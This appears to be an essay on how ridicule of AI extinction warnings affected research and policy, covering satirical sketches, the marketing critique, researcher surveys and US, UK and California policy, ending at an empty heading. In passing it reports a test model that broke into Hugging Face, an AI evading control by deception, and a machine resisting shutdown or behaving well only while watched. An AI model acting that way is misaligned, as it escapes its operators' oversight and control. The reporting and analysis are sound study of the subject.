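At the end of September 2026, President Trump met the heads of the big AI companies at the White House, and they signed an agreement under which the industry would largely oversee itself. *The Daily Show*, a satirical news programme, mocked it twice within a week. Its host Jordan Klepper compared the meeting to "the Last Supper, if everyone there believed they were the Son of God". The agreement was only "morally binding", so no court will enforce it. Welch (2026), in *'The Daily Show' Takes Down Trump's 'Morally Binding' Agreement With AI CEOs*, reports that Klepper treated the phrase as proof that everyone was doomed.

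Jon Stewart returned to the subject on 5 October with a clip of Senator Ted Cruz, who said there were going to be killer robots and "I'd rather they be American killer robots than Chinese killer robots". Stewart replied, "May I offer a third option: No killer robots. Maybe?" *Jon Stewart Exposes Donald Trump’s Potentially World-Ending Grift* (Boyle, 2026) also describes Stewart's response to Trump's assurance that "seriously high-IQ people" would be watching over each other. Stewart compared this to the 2008 financial crisis, when very clever people had also been watching over each other.

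Both jokes contain arguments. One uses the financial crisis as a counterexample to the idea that intelligent people can be trusted to regulate themselves. The other, the reply to Cruz, points out a false dilemma, since he offered two options when there might be a third. Cruz could answer that America can't choose the third option on its own, because China may build the robots whatever America does. The better question is then whether the two countries could reach an agreement and check that both were keeping it.

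Stewart accepted that AI might be dangerous and asked why the government wouldn't slow it down instead of handing regulation to people with an obvious conflict of interest. The segment ended with a cuddly mascot for Meta's AI assistant. According to The A.V. Club's *Jon Stewart confronts AI's cuddly little avatar of destruction*, the mascot danced and squeaked until Stewart refused to be charmed, then threatened to get into the water systems and launch missiles. A viewer who knew nothing about AI risk would have learned from this that a system can seem friendly because its makers designed it to, and that you can't tell from its manner what it will do.

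Suzy Shepherd's short film *Writing Doom* (2024) makes fun of people who think the problem of AI risk is easy. A team of television writers has to make a superintelligent AI the villain of its next series. They keep suggesting ways for the humans to win, and a new colleague who has studied machine learning explains why each would fail. The film won a competition run by the Future of Life Institute. It conveys much more of the reasoning than a joke about paperclips does, although Shepherd wrote both the objections and the replies and could ensure that the expert won.

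### Are the warnings a sales pitch?

Much of the comedy about AI companies draws on the suspicion that their warnings are a kind of advertising. The suspicion goes back at least to February 2019, when OpenAI announced a text generator called GPT-2 but held back the full version for fear of misuse. The announcement made news around the world, and some researchers accused the company of seeking publicity. OpenAI released the full model that November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

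In autumn 2026, the science writer Philip Ball suggested in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026) that alarm about AI can work as salesmanship even when it is sincere, because a technology that could wipe out civilisation must be very powerful. He did not think the warnings were purely cynical, and he believed that both Evan Hubinger and Jacob Coxon, whose resignation from Anthropic set off that autumn's argument, were sincere. In his essay for *Prospect*, Ball also argued that the industry had spent years cultivating a myth of super-smart men whose inventions nobody else can understand, and that these men now seemed to believe it themselves.

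Gary Marcus argues that a decade of "Doomer" talk has made the leading AI companies richer and more powerful. Whenever doomers cry that AI will kill everyone, he writes, "VCs [venture capitalists] toss in billions more." He still thinks some companies really do believe their own warnings. He also accepts that AI is already doing harm and poses many real risks, and he expects machines to become superintelligent eventually.

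The early history supports him. Elon Musk helped found OpenAI in 2015 partly because he feared what Google might do with advanced AI. Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who has given large sums to AI safety work, led Anthropic's first big funding round in 2021. Fear of AI helped create the companies now racing to build it. However, Musk and Tallinn put up money because they were worried, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the worry was a sales technique.

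There is less reason to think that fear explains the money coming in now. Berkowitz reports that Anthropic is on course for revenue of more than $100 billion a year, over ten times its level a year earlier. Investors would find that attractive without warnings of doom, and Swoboda and colleagues found no evidence that such warnings drive investment. The warnings could even put investors off, since most companies would avoid saying that their product might kill its users just before a share sale. Berkowitz jokes that Anthropic's planned public share sale could make Amodei a multibillionaire if he "doesn't scare everyone off first".

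Another version of the charge is that companies want rules that would hurt their competitors. Strange (2026), in *SNL Roasts Anthropic’s Dario Amodei As Stuttering, Double Talking Doom Hustler*, reports sceptics' suspicion that Anthropic and OpenAI are trying to create a government-backed cartel, and adds that regulation could hold back the free models that threaten their profits. The computer scientist Andrew Ng made a similar accusation in 2023. Economists call this pattern "bootleggers and Baptists", a phrase Bruce Yandle coined in 1983. Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers supported them because they removed legal competition.

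Rules that only a rich company can afford to follow do protect rich companies, so the worry is reasonable. But it implies that big companies should welcome such rules when legislators propose them, and their record is mixed. In 2024 California's legislature passed a safety bill, SB 1047, that covered only models costing more than $100 million to train. Because it exempted small developers, the bill would have done little to protect big companies from smaller competitors. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic asked for changes and then said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

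Yandle's example also shows that supporters' motives don't determine whether a policy is good. If Sunday drinking did serious harm, the ban might have been a good law even though the bootleggers liked it.

### Who was worried before there was anything to sell?

The warnings are older than the companies, which is the simplest reply to the charge that they are marketing. Turing and Wiener gave theirs decades before anyone could sell an AI system, and Bostrom published *Superintelligence* the year before OpenAI was founded. Ball agrees that Coxon and Hubinger were repeating claims that people had made for years. Amodei co-wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a well-known 2016 paper, five years before he helped to found Anthropic. The paper was about accidents involving AI systems, not extinction, but he was clearly working on AI safety before he had a company to promote.

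This means the companies didn't invent the fear, but they could still be using it as marketing now, just as a burglar alarm company can use people's fear of burglars.

Many people who give the warnings also have little to gain from the companies' success. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak more freely. Yudkowsky wants the companies to stop, which would ruin them. Coxon gave up a job at Anthropic and wrote, "This is not a marketing stunt." He added that executives and senior researchers tone down their language in the press to sound sensible but express fear among themselves. If he is right, the companies' public warnings understate what their staff believe. But he is one witness, and outsiders cannot check what he heard.

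People who warn about AI danger can have something to gain even if they have no stake in an AI company. Marcus estimates that doomers have raised perhaps close to a billion dollars, and some of them have written bestsellers.

Ball thinks sincerity doesn't matter because building AI does not make someone an authority on the end of the world. When CNN asked Coxon how extinction would happen, he pointed to a recent incident in which a model OpenAI was testing broke into the data platform Hugging Face. Ball thought the interviewer should have asked whether that was all Coxon had. He also complained that nobody asked how Hubinger had arrived at his figure of more than 10%. He was equally unimpressed with Senator Bernie Sanders, who used ridicule himself when he told the BBC that a person would have to be a "moron" not to listen when the experts themselves were worried.

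Ball's criticism is stronger than the marketing charge because it would hold even if everyone involved were honest. The warnings may still be right, but people who sincerely believe them still need to explain how the danger would arise.

### Do warnings about extinction hide present harms?

Ball also makes a version of the distraction argument. Drawing on Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, he says that talk of extinction can be a smokescreen for present harms, such as fraud, faked political videos, sexual images of children and the use of artists' work without permission. The talk can also shift blame from the company to the machine. News outlets reported that OpenAI's model had "gone rogue", but Melanie Mitchell pointed out that the company had turned off the usual safeguards against hacking and accidentally left the model a route to the internet.

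Mitchell is surely right that OpenAI was responsible. Ball adds that the AI was never out of control because its operators could have switched it off at any time "had they been paying attention". That condition matters because people who worry about loss of control expect operators to be inattentive sometimes. The incident was both OpenAI's failure and a small example of the problem they describe.

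Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the smokescreen claim in three preregistered survey experiments with a total of 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They published the results in *PNAS* in 2025 as *Existential Risk Narratives about AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms*. They randomly assigned participants to read news headlines about AI as a possible catastrophe, about its current harms, such as discrimination and misinformation, or about its benefits. They then asked how worried participants were about various risks.

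Hoes and Gilardi found that headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but found no sign that this made them less worried about present harms. Participants were considerably more concerned about present harms than about extinction, whichever headlines they had read.

The experiments don't answer the whole objection. A person can worry about two things at once, but a parliamentary committee can't use the same afternoon for both superintelligence and fraud, and newspapers have limited space and funders limited money. Reading a few headlines is also different from following months of coverage. Defending the smokescreen claim would require showing that legislators or editors dropped work on present harms because they had turned to extinction risk, and people who make the claim usually don't offer such evidence.

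### How did audiences take the 2026 sketches?

Journalists read the SNL parody of Amodei in opposite ways. Strange took it as a sign that the public no longer believes the companies' "AI doom marketing", while the summary of *Anthropic's Dario Amodei portrayed on Saturday Night Live* (Combs, 2026) presents it as a sign that worries about AI have entered the mainstream. Pearl laughed and felt there had briefly been "a drop of sanity" in the debate. Yann LeCun, a long-standing critic of the extinction warnings, replied to a clip with a row of laughing faces. *Saturday Night Live Ends Jalen Brunson's Winning Streak* (Perkins, 2026) called the whole episode listless. These reactions come from people who write about television or have already taken a side on AI.

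The Amodei episode must have had fewer than 5.2 million viewers. NBC announced that figure for the episode of 31 October, which it said was the most watched of the season so far, according to *"Saturday Night Live" Hits Season High with Host Inde Navarrette* (The Futon Critic, 2026). Many more people will have seen clips online, but a view can last a few seconds, and neither the broadcast audience nor the number of online views measures what people thought afterwards.

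A poll before and after the broadcast wouldn't help much either. Coxon resigned, Amodei published his essay and Trump mocked him on social media in the same few weeks, so any of these could have changed opinion. No published experiment seems to have shown the sketches to a randomly chosen group and compared it with another. Jazaieri and Rucker's experiments suggest that the parody would slightly lower Amodei's reputation, but they give little idea of how it would affect belief in the danger.

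Whom viewers think a sketch mocks may depend on what they already believed. In 2009 Heather LaMarre and colleagues studied reactions to Stephen Colbert, who played a pompous conservative commentator on television. Conservatives and liberals found him equally funny, but conservatives were more likely to think that he only pretended to be joking and meant what he said. Viewers of the Amodei sketch could split in the same way. Those who fear AI might see a man who cannot hide the truth, while those who don't might see a salesman who has lost control of his pitch.

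## Did ridicule slow research on AI safety?

Many AI researchers dismissed warnings about AI well before comedians took up the subject. In 2009 their main American professional association convened a panel on the field's long-term future. The panel was "overall skeptical of the radical views expressed by futurists and science-fiction authors", and doubted that people would lose control of intelligent systems on a large scale. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) quotes this verdict and a long list of ruder ones. Critics had called the concern "crypto-religious" and "comical", and the people who held it "fearmongers" and "AI weenies". The list shows that mockery was common, but not that it led anyone to choose a different research topic.

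### Krueger's account from inside the field

David Krueger, a machine learning professor at the University of Montreal, writes in his memoir *Diary of a Doomer* (2026) that he went into deep learning, the neural network method behind today's AI, largely because he feared where it would lead. When he started his master's degree at Montreal in 2013, he hoped the experts would have good reasons not to worry, but most of them had not thought about the question. Over drinks, a colleague asked what would happen once AI surpassed people. Krueger said it would probably eat the earth, and everyone looked at him as if he were crazy.

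Bostrom's *Superintelligence* made the subject harder to avoid. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning and one of Krueger's supervisors, thought people were worried because they read too much science fiction, and played down the danger on Canadian radio. When Bengio sent the broadcast to his research group's mailing list, Krueger objected. The argument ran to 66 replies, 21 from Krueger and 11 from Bengio. Krueger remembers that virtually everyone he talked to in those years mocked him or called him crazy, but Bengio was at least willing to discuss the subject with him.

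Stuart Russell of Berkeley, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, began warning publicly about AI risk in 2013. His support should have made it hard to claim that no serious computer scientist was worried. But according to Krueger, deep learning researchers wrote Russell off as a specialist in "good old-fashioned AI", the older approach in which programmers wrote rules by hand. This was a poor reason to ignore him, because his argument applied to any machine that pursues a badly chosen goal, whether or not it uses deep learning.

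By 2016 the mockery had mostly given way to politeness. When Krueger told strangers at conferences that he was trying to stop AI from killing everyone, they would say that was cool and describe their own work on computer vision. He felt they were treating him like a member of a cult, changing the subject to avoid hearing about his beliefs.

Krueger is recalling events from a decade ago, and he has a cause to promote. When he wrote *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (2026), he was running Evitable, a nonprofit he founded to help society confront the risks of AI. The old emails he quotes are better evidence than his memory of conversations, and they show that he was arguing against his supervisor and much of his field.

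### What Ng and LeCun objected to

In 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese technology company Baidu, joked that he didn't work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) summarises the argument behind the joke, which is that the future is too uncertain for such worries to be useful and researchers have more immediate and better-defined problems to solve.

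Russell replied that the comparison was false because nobody was trying to move billions of people to Mars, whereas companies were already spending heavily to make AI more capable. He thought AI development was more like planning to move the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe there. Russell was right that the work had begun, but Ng could still argue that it would take so long that early preparations would be useless, so they disagreed partly about timing.

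Yann LeCun, for years the chief AI scientist at Meta, told the BBC in 2023 that fears of AI taking over the world were "preposterously ridiculous". *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists his estimate of the chance of catastrophe as below 0.01%. He had given his reasons in a 2019 article with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador. They argued that people want to dominate each other because this helped their ancestors survive, and that a machine without that evolutionary history would have no such drive. In an online debate that followed, Russell answered that even a machine whose only goal is to fetch coffee would have a reason to stay switched on, because it couldn't fetch the coffee otherwise. LeCun thought engineers would build in safeguards and correct mistakes as they found them.

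Both men gave reasons along with their ridicule. A young researcher who dropped the subject after hearing them might have been embarrassed by the jokes or persuaded by the reasons.

### What raised the subject's standing

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety", the 2016 paper that Amodei co-wrote, gave machine learning researchers five problems they could work on without believing in superintelligence, and illustrated them with a cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase because nobody told it not to, or cover up a mess so that it no longer sees any. It might behave well only while people are checking, try something dangerous while learning, or fail in a building unlike the one where it trained. The same year, researchers held what Krueger calls the first workshop on AI safety at a leading machine learning conference.

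Krueger says safety researchers had to present a "sanitized" version of their subject that left out extinction. If so, the stigma attached to extinction more than to safety. The scientists in Kempner's study likewise kept working on sensitive topics but removed the sensitive words.

Language models then made part of the alignment problem obvious. Around 2020, GPT-3 could do many useful things, but getting it to do them took skill because its developers had trained it to continue text, not to follow instructions. Companies needed alignment methods to turn such models into products. According to Krueger, most of the field had dismissed alignment as a non-issue, and within a few years everyone accepted it as a core technical problem, though usually not as a threat to human existence. He thinks the field became interested because the methods were useful, not out of curiosity or fear.

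Some sceptics had judged the danger of AI by the systems that existed at the time. In *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency*, Carlini recalls a dinner that OpenAI held to discuss GPT-2, a text generator whose full version it had withheld. He went as Google's representative to argue that this caution was unreasonable. He now says he was "right for the wrong reasons", since GPT-2 was harmless only because it was so incompetent, and the people who worried about its successors had a point.

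From 2021, Krueger noticed that professors who had been in the field as long as he had were becoming afraid. Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio went public with their fears in 2023, and their explanations for not worrying sooner have little to do with ridicule. Hinton told the *New York Times* he had thought that AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, and no longer did. Bengio changed his mind after seeing what ChatGPT could do. He later wrote that it is painful for researchers to think that their own work might be very destructive, and that people tend to push such thoughts aside, as he thought he and his colleagues had done.

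On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that Krueger had initiated. The signatories agreed that reducing the danger of extinction from AI should be a global priority, on a par with preventing pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Hinton, Bengio, Russell and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the signatories, but no leader from Meta signed.

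The Center for AI Safety wanted its *Statement on AI Risk* to address the fear of speaking out. The preface says that it can be difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that the statement is meant to create "common knowledge" of how many experts share that concern. A fact is common knowledge when everybody knows it and knows that everybody else knows it. Suppose half the members of a department worry about extinction, but each thinks the others would laugh. All of them stay quiet, and their silence seems to confirm that nobody is worried. A joint statement can end this because no one has to speak first.

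Hundreds of AI researchers signed the statement, so many must have been willing to speak once others did. However, ChatGPT had come out only six months earlier, and we can't tell how many would have signed it in 2021. The signatures also didn't settle the argument. In his letter to readers the following week, *Existential Risk?*, Ng wrote that he respected some of the signatories but didn't understand their concern. Freethink's *If we’re going to label AI an “extinction risk”*, by a professor of AI, complained that the statement was bound to cause alarm and should have been more specific about the danger.

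### What researchers said in surveys

Surveys can show what researchers thought while the subject was still disreputable, because respondents could answer without their colleagues knowing. In 2012 and 2013, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom surveyed the 100 most cited authors in AI. Katja Grace of AI Impacts and her colleagues then ran larger surveys of people who had published at leading AI conferences. All four surveys included a question about how likely it was that the long-run effect of human-level AI would be "extremely bad".

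| Survey | Replies | Response rate | Example given of "extremely bad" | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–13, most cited authors | 29 | 29% | existential catastrophe | mean 8% |
| 2016, conference authors | 352 | 21% | human extinction | median 5% |
| 2022, conference authors | 738 | 17% | human extinction | median 5% |
| 2023, conference authors | 2,778 | about 15% | human extinction | median 5% |

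The median respondent gave extinction or a similar outcome a 5% chance in both 2016 and 2023, although the topic's reputation changed enormously in between. At the time of the earlier estimate, by Krueger's account, colleagues at conferences changed the subject when AI risk came up. Researchers may have been more worried than they sounded. It is also possible that 5% is a convenient answer for people who think something is unlikely and have never tried to calculate its probability.

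The 2023 survey gives some reason to suspect the second. It worded its questions differently for different groups of respondents. One group estimated the chance that "future AI advances" would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and their median answer was 5%. Another group estimated the chance that people's inability to control advanced AI would cause the same outcome, and their median was 10%. Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause that outcome, so the second estimate should not be higher than the first. A third group considered only the next 100 years and gave a mean of 14.4%, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum*, compared with 16.2% with no time limit. These figures show that many researchers did not rule out a catastrophe, but differences of a few percentage points mean little.

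Medians also obscure the views of the more worried respondents. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal, notes that 38% of respondents in 2023 put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more.

Opinion about research priorities moved much more. About half of respondents in 2016 wanted society to give AI safety research higher priority, and about 70% did in 2022 and 2023. Since their estimates of the danger had not risen, they may have become more confident that safety research could achieve something, or that supporting it was respectable.

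The 2023 survey remains the usual reference for probabilities. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), which posed the same question to 241 AI models instead of people, still used it for comparison in November 2026. The survey that Sandle reported that month was about policy, and a majority of respondents supported slowing or stopping the most advanced work. A researcher who has given the same 5% estimate for ten years could have joined that majority without changing that estimate, because the systems now seem much closer.

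### Cold fusion and the reputation trap

The philosopher Huw Price has tried to explain how researchers come to avoid an entire subject. In 2012 he was planning a Cambridge research centre on existential risk with the astronomer Martin Rees and the donor Jaan Tallinn. In *Risk and Scientific Reputation*, Price (2022) recalls telling Rees that some of the topics had a reputation for being "a bit flakey". Rees agreed, and said that was why the project mattered. They hoped that Cambridge's reputation would make it safer for others to study these topics.

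Price's main example is cold fusion. In March 1989 the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced that they had produced nuclear fusion on a tabletop by passing a current through heavy water with a palladium electrode. If true, their claim would have meant almost unlimited clean energy. Many laboratories tried to reproduce the result and most failed. Within months, physicists generally regarded the claim as disreputable as well as false.

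Price calls what happened next to cold fusion a reputation trap. Scientists outside the trap won't examine the subject because they would lose standing, and nobody listens to the scientists inside because they have already lost theirs. When someone reports a positive result, others ignore it because cold fusion is pseudoscience, and they justify that label by pointing to the failed experiments of 1989. The reasoning is circular, because new results could show that the old failures were misleading.

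*Gatekeeping* (Messinger, Metzler and Price, 2026) retells a story by the physicist David Goodstein that resembles Krueger's experience at conferences. In 1993 Goodstein's friend Franco Scaramuzzi told physicists at the University of Rome that new experiments had answered the main criticisms of cold fusion. They listened politely, and if they took anything away, it was sadness that such a fine scientist was still obsessed with the subject. Goodstein also saw damage inside the field, where researchers avoided criticising each other for fear of helping their enemies. This allowed cranks to flourish, which gave outsiders another reason to stay away.

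Cold fusion is an awkward example, though, because the sceptics may well have been right. Why Evolution Is True's *Cold fusion back in the spotlight (courtesy of Templeton)* (2015) objects that scientists had a physical reason to doubt cold fusion, because nobody had detected the gamma rays that fusion should produce. Price bet several critics that at least one of two inventors would have fairly convincing evidence of a working device within three years, and in 2019 three physicists judged that he had lost. A team funded by Google spent about $10 million on careful experiments and found no sign of the effect, although it learned useful things about materials. Messinger and colleagues report a modest revival, with government funding in the United States and Europe, but some of them work in the field themselves.

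From outside, a subject caught in a reputation trap can look the same as one that scientists have rightly abandoned, and the people working on it will insist that it is a trap either way. Google's approach was a sensible way to find out, because the company could withstand a failure and its reputation did not depend on the answer.

AI safety was never as isolated as cold fusion. Bostrom's book was a bestseller, and in 2015 the Future of Life Institute gave about $7 million, mostly from Elon Musk, to 37 research projects on making AI safe and beneficial. Anyone with a computer can also use a language model to see some of the faults that safety researchers had described, while proponents of cold fusion have never had a repeatable experiment that convinced other physicists.

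### How much evidence does it take to dismiss a danger?

In June 2023, an editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, called such dismissiveness "little short of reckless". He argued that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. He drew on the philosopher Heather Douglas, who observes that an emergency room treats many people for heart attacks they are not having, because sending home one real patient would be far worse. People who want to investigate a danger therefore have to show only that it is not negligible, but those who want to dismiss it have to be almost certain. Price's argument does not depend on cold fusion being real, because it is about how much harm a mistake would do.

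A small calculation shows how this works. Suppose a research programme costs $100 million, and the catastrophe it studies would do $10 trillion of damage, far less than extinction would. If the danger is real, the research would reduce the expected damage by 1%, or $100 billion. The programme is then worth its cost if the probability *p* that the danger is real satisfies

*p* × $100 billion > $100 million, or *p* > 0.1%.

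On these figures, a critic has to be more than 99.9% sure that there is no danger to reject the programme, and a confident joke about Mars doesn't justify that much certainty. If *p* is 5%, the typical answer in the surveys, the expected benefit is $5 billion, fifty times the cost.

The same reasoning, however, would justify investigating almost anything. If the damage is $10 quadrillion, a thousand times greater, the threshold falls to one in a million, and few people can be that sure a strange idea is false. There are thousands of strange ideas, and a government that spent $100 million on each would run out of money. Price accepts that this objection, which is related to Pascal's mugging, is reasonable. He gives the usual reply that the probabilities for AI are far from tiny, and adds that we have to rely on the expertise of whoever raises the alarm.

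That reply is good for 2023, but it would have been weaker in 2013, when few leading scientists had spoken up. If ridicule keeps experts quiet, Price's test will miss the dangers people ridicule.

His argument also supports some responses much better than others. A halt to AI development might cost $1 trillion in lost benefits. Even if it prevented half of the $10 trillion in damage, it would be worth its cost only if *p* were above 20%. People who accept the case for research can therefore consistently reject a halt, unless they think the damage would be far greater, as anyone worried about extinction would.

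### Other reasons for a slow start

The calculation also depends on whether research can help. Michael Littman, a computer scientist, said in a 2015 interview quoted by Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy that designing protections against superintelligence was like engineering airbags before anyone had thought of cars. If he was right, research at that time might have reduced the expected damage by only one part in 100,000. On the same figures, a $100 million programme would barely have been worth its cost even if the danger were certain. A scientist who believed in the danger and wasn't embarrassed about it could therefore still have decided to wait.

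Littman's point explains much of the slow start. Before 2012, researchers had no learning systems capable enough to fail in ways worth studying. Much of the early work was mathematics or philosophy about imaginary agents, and machine learning conferences rarely publish that kind of work on any subject. Some of it proved useful, such as the analysis of why a machine might resist being switched off, so Littman was too pessimistic. But most of the experiments that persuaded other researchers required systems that did not exist yet.

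The date by which researchers expected advanced AI also mattered. In the 2016 survey, respondents' combined forecast gave an even chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2061, so a researcher planning a career that year could reasonably have left AI safety to the next generation. The forecast was almost the same in 2022, then moved to 2047 in 2023.

Krueger gave another reason, from the field's history, in *Facing AI extinction*, a 2023 article for *New Scientist*. He argued that after several cycles of hype and disappointment, most AI researchers had stopped asking what would happen if they succeeded in reproducing human intelligence, and had narrowed their ambitions to tasks such as driving. When outsiders raised the question again, researchers were too quick to call them ignorant. In this account, embarrassment still plays a part, but much of it came from the field's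 own failure to deliver what it had promised.

Deep learning had a similar start. In 2009 a professor told Krueger's class that neural networks "don't work", and Krueger says supervisors used to warn students off them, as they later did with alignment. Deep learning recovered within a few years after a neural network won a major image recognition contest in 2012. Academics often discourage work on topics that have yet to produce results, even when no one ridicules those topics.

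### Is there direct evidence of harm?

Krueger made the strongest statement, telling a Canadian parliamentary committee that extinction was a taboo topic for most of his time in the field and that researchers "feared for their careers if they talked about it". He said this set back public discussion by years. In his memoir, he describes students complaining to him, half a dozen times at every AI conference, that they wanted to work on alignment but their professors called it a waste of time. He says that even in the 2020s, worried researchers dropped hints to see how a colleague reacted before admitting what they thought.

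These accounts are anecdotal and describe different things. The hints are a sign of self-censorship, while the professors' advice could have been ordinary career guidance about a topic with few publications and no obvious method. Krueger does not name anyone who lost a job or a grant over the subject. He argued about extinction from 2013 onwards and still became a professor, and Russell gave the BBC's Reith Lectures in 2021. However, people who gave up and left the field are unlikely to have written about their time in it, so their experiences may be missing from this evidence.

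Yampolskiy reports more direct pressure. After he co-wrote a paper on how somebody might deliberately build a malevolent AI, some senior researchers contacted him and his co-authors, worried about how it might affect the future and funding of AI research. They seem to have feared that people would take the paper too seriously, and did not ridicule it themselves.

There is no good evidence about rejected papers, because nobody seems to have compared how often conferences turned down work on extinction with how often they turned down equally speculative work on other subjects. Nor has anyone published a survey like Kempner's that asks AI researchers whether they dropped a project or described it differently because of what colleagues would think. Such a survey would be fairly cheap, and many people who were students in 2014 still work in the field.

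The order of events suggests that ridicule delayed technical research by a few years at most. Krueger says the mockery was worst between 2013 and about 2015. By 2016, only four years after deep learning's breakthrough, safety had a widely read research agenda and a conference workshop, and it expanded when language models made it profitable. Open discussion of extinction didn't begin until 2023. Krueger says that by then many researchers had been worried for a year or two and were still sounding each other out in private. This is the best sign that fear of looking foolish delayed open discussion.

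## Has ridicule changed government policy on AI?

American officials have laughed at warnings about AI and later acted on them, and have also blocked laws based on warnings they had agreed with.

| Date | What officials said | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | President Biden's press secretary laughed at a question about everyone on Earth dying | Biden ordered AI companies to share safety test results that October |
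| September 2024 | Governor Gavin Newsom agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe | He vetoed an AI safety bill, then signed a weaker one a year later |
| February 2025 | Vice President JD Vance dismissed "hand-wringing about safety" | President Trump had already revoked Biden's order |
| May 2026 | The presidential adviser David Sacks accused "doomers" of exploiting a powerful new model | Trump dropped an order on reviewing models before release, then signed a weaker one in June |
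| September 2026 | Trump called AI catastrophe a "hoax" | He made a voluntary agreement with AI companies and set up a "Super Intelligence Force" |
| December 2026 | Trump said superintelligence "might be too super" | He has set no new limits so far |

Mockery changed a decision only if the decision would have been different without it. Officials can also use mockery to defend something they already wanted for commercial or strategic reasons, which looks much the same from outside. The order of events, the reasons officials gave, and what they did when their incentives changed help distinguish the two cases.

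### Laughter at the White House

On 30 March 2023 Peter Doocy of Fox News asked the press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, about an open letter from the Future of Life Institute that called for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Doocy said the signatories saw "profound risks to society and humanity", and she gave a serious answer about the administration's principles for AI. He then quoted Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had written in *Time* that without an indefinite halt "literally everyone on Earth will die", and asked, "Would you agree that does not sound good?" The White House transcript records laughter, and Jean-Pierre laughed too. "It sounds crazy," Doocy went on. "But is it?" She said the administration was taking the matter very seriously.

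Although some people were probably laughing at Doocy's understatement, he had raised the same subject a moment earlier without getting a laugh. The main difference was that he now mentioned extinction. David Krueger noticed something similar among AI researchers, who accepted work on safety long before they would talk about everyone dying.

The government acted despite the laughter. Five weeks later Vice President Kamala Harris called in the heads of four AI companies, and on 30 October President Biden signed an executive order on AI. It required companies to share safety test results with the government, although The Standard's *Who killed Trump's AI order?* calls it a light-touch approach that relied heavily on voluntary commitments. The order's definition of a potentially dangerous model included one that could evade human control through deception.

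Science fiction may have helped prompt the order. Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press that he and the president had watched a *Mission: Impossible* film with a rogue AI as the villain, and that it had given Biden more to worry about. The order took seven months, which is fast for a government. Biden's staff might have written a stricter one if nobody had found the subject funny, but none of them seems to have said so.

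### "Science fiction" in California

SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that covered only very expensive models, would have required developers to write safety plans and keep the ability to shut a model down. The state could have sued them if a model caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. Andrew Ng told the *Financial Times* that the bill created liability for "science-fiction risks". Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic congresswoman from Silicon Valley, complained more politely that it concentrated on hypothetical existential risks and neglected demonstrable ones such as misinformation and discrimination. That September, Governor Newsom also distinguished demonstrable risks from hypothetical ones, and said he was worried about the bill's effect on the state's AI industry.

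Yet when he vetoed the bill on 29 September, he wrote that California could not afford to wait for a major catastrophe before acting. His main stated objection was that the bill judged models by their size and cost, so it would miss small models used for dangerous tasks and burden large ones used for harmless tasks. Taken at face value, this is an argument for a broader law, which makes it an odd reason to side with OpenAI, Google and Meta, which opposed the bill because they thought it demanded too much.

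A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which makes large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model that evades its developer's control, so Californian law now covers a risk that had been called science fiction. But SB 53 left out the earlier bill's shutdown requirement and much of its liability. The cost to developers was not the only thing that had changed, since models had improved and a panel of experts that Newsom appointed had recommended more transparency. Still, his decision to sign a less costly law about catastrophe after rejecting the earlier one is hard to explain if he thought the danger was silly. The phrase "science fiction" probably did more to give the earlier bill's opponents a public argument than to change his mind.

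### Vance's speech and the renamed institutes

Vance told a summit in Paris on 11 February 2025 that nobody would win the AI future "by hand-wringing about safety". According to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, he also suggested that companies asking for regulation might be trying to crush their future competitors. (The column's author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic.) The administration had already abandoned the policy Vance was mocking. The Republican platform had promised in July 2024 to repeal Biden's executive order on AI, and Trump revoked it on 20 January, his first day back in office. The speech is nonetheless often remembered as the moment when America turned against AI safety.

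Three days after the speech, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The timing suggests that ministers wanted to please Washington. But the government said the institute would focus on serious dangers such as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. If talk of catastrophe had embarrassed ministers, they would more likely have dropped the work on those dangers than the work on bias.

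The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and said that such standards would no longer limit innovators. The word "safety", which had become embarrassing, was now gone from both institutes' names. Testing continued, and in May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the renamed American centre early access to their models. Like the scientists in Joanna Kempner's survey, the institutes continued sensitive work under less contentious names.

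### Sacks and the "doomer industrial complex"

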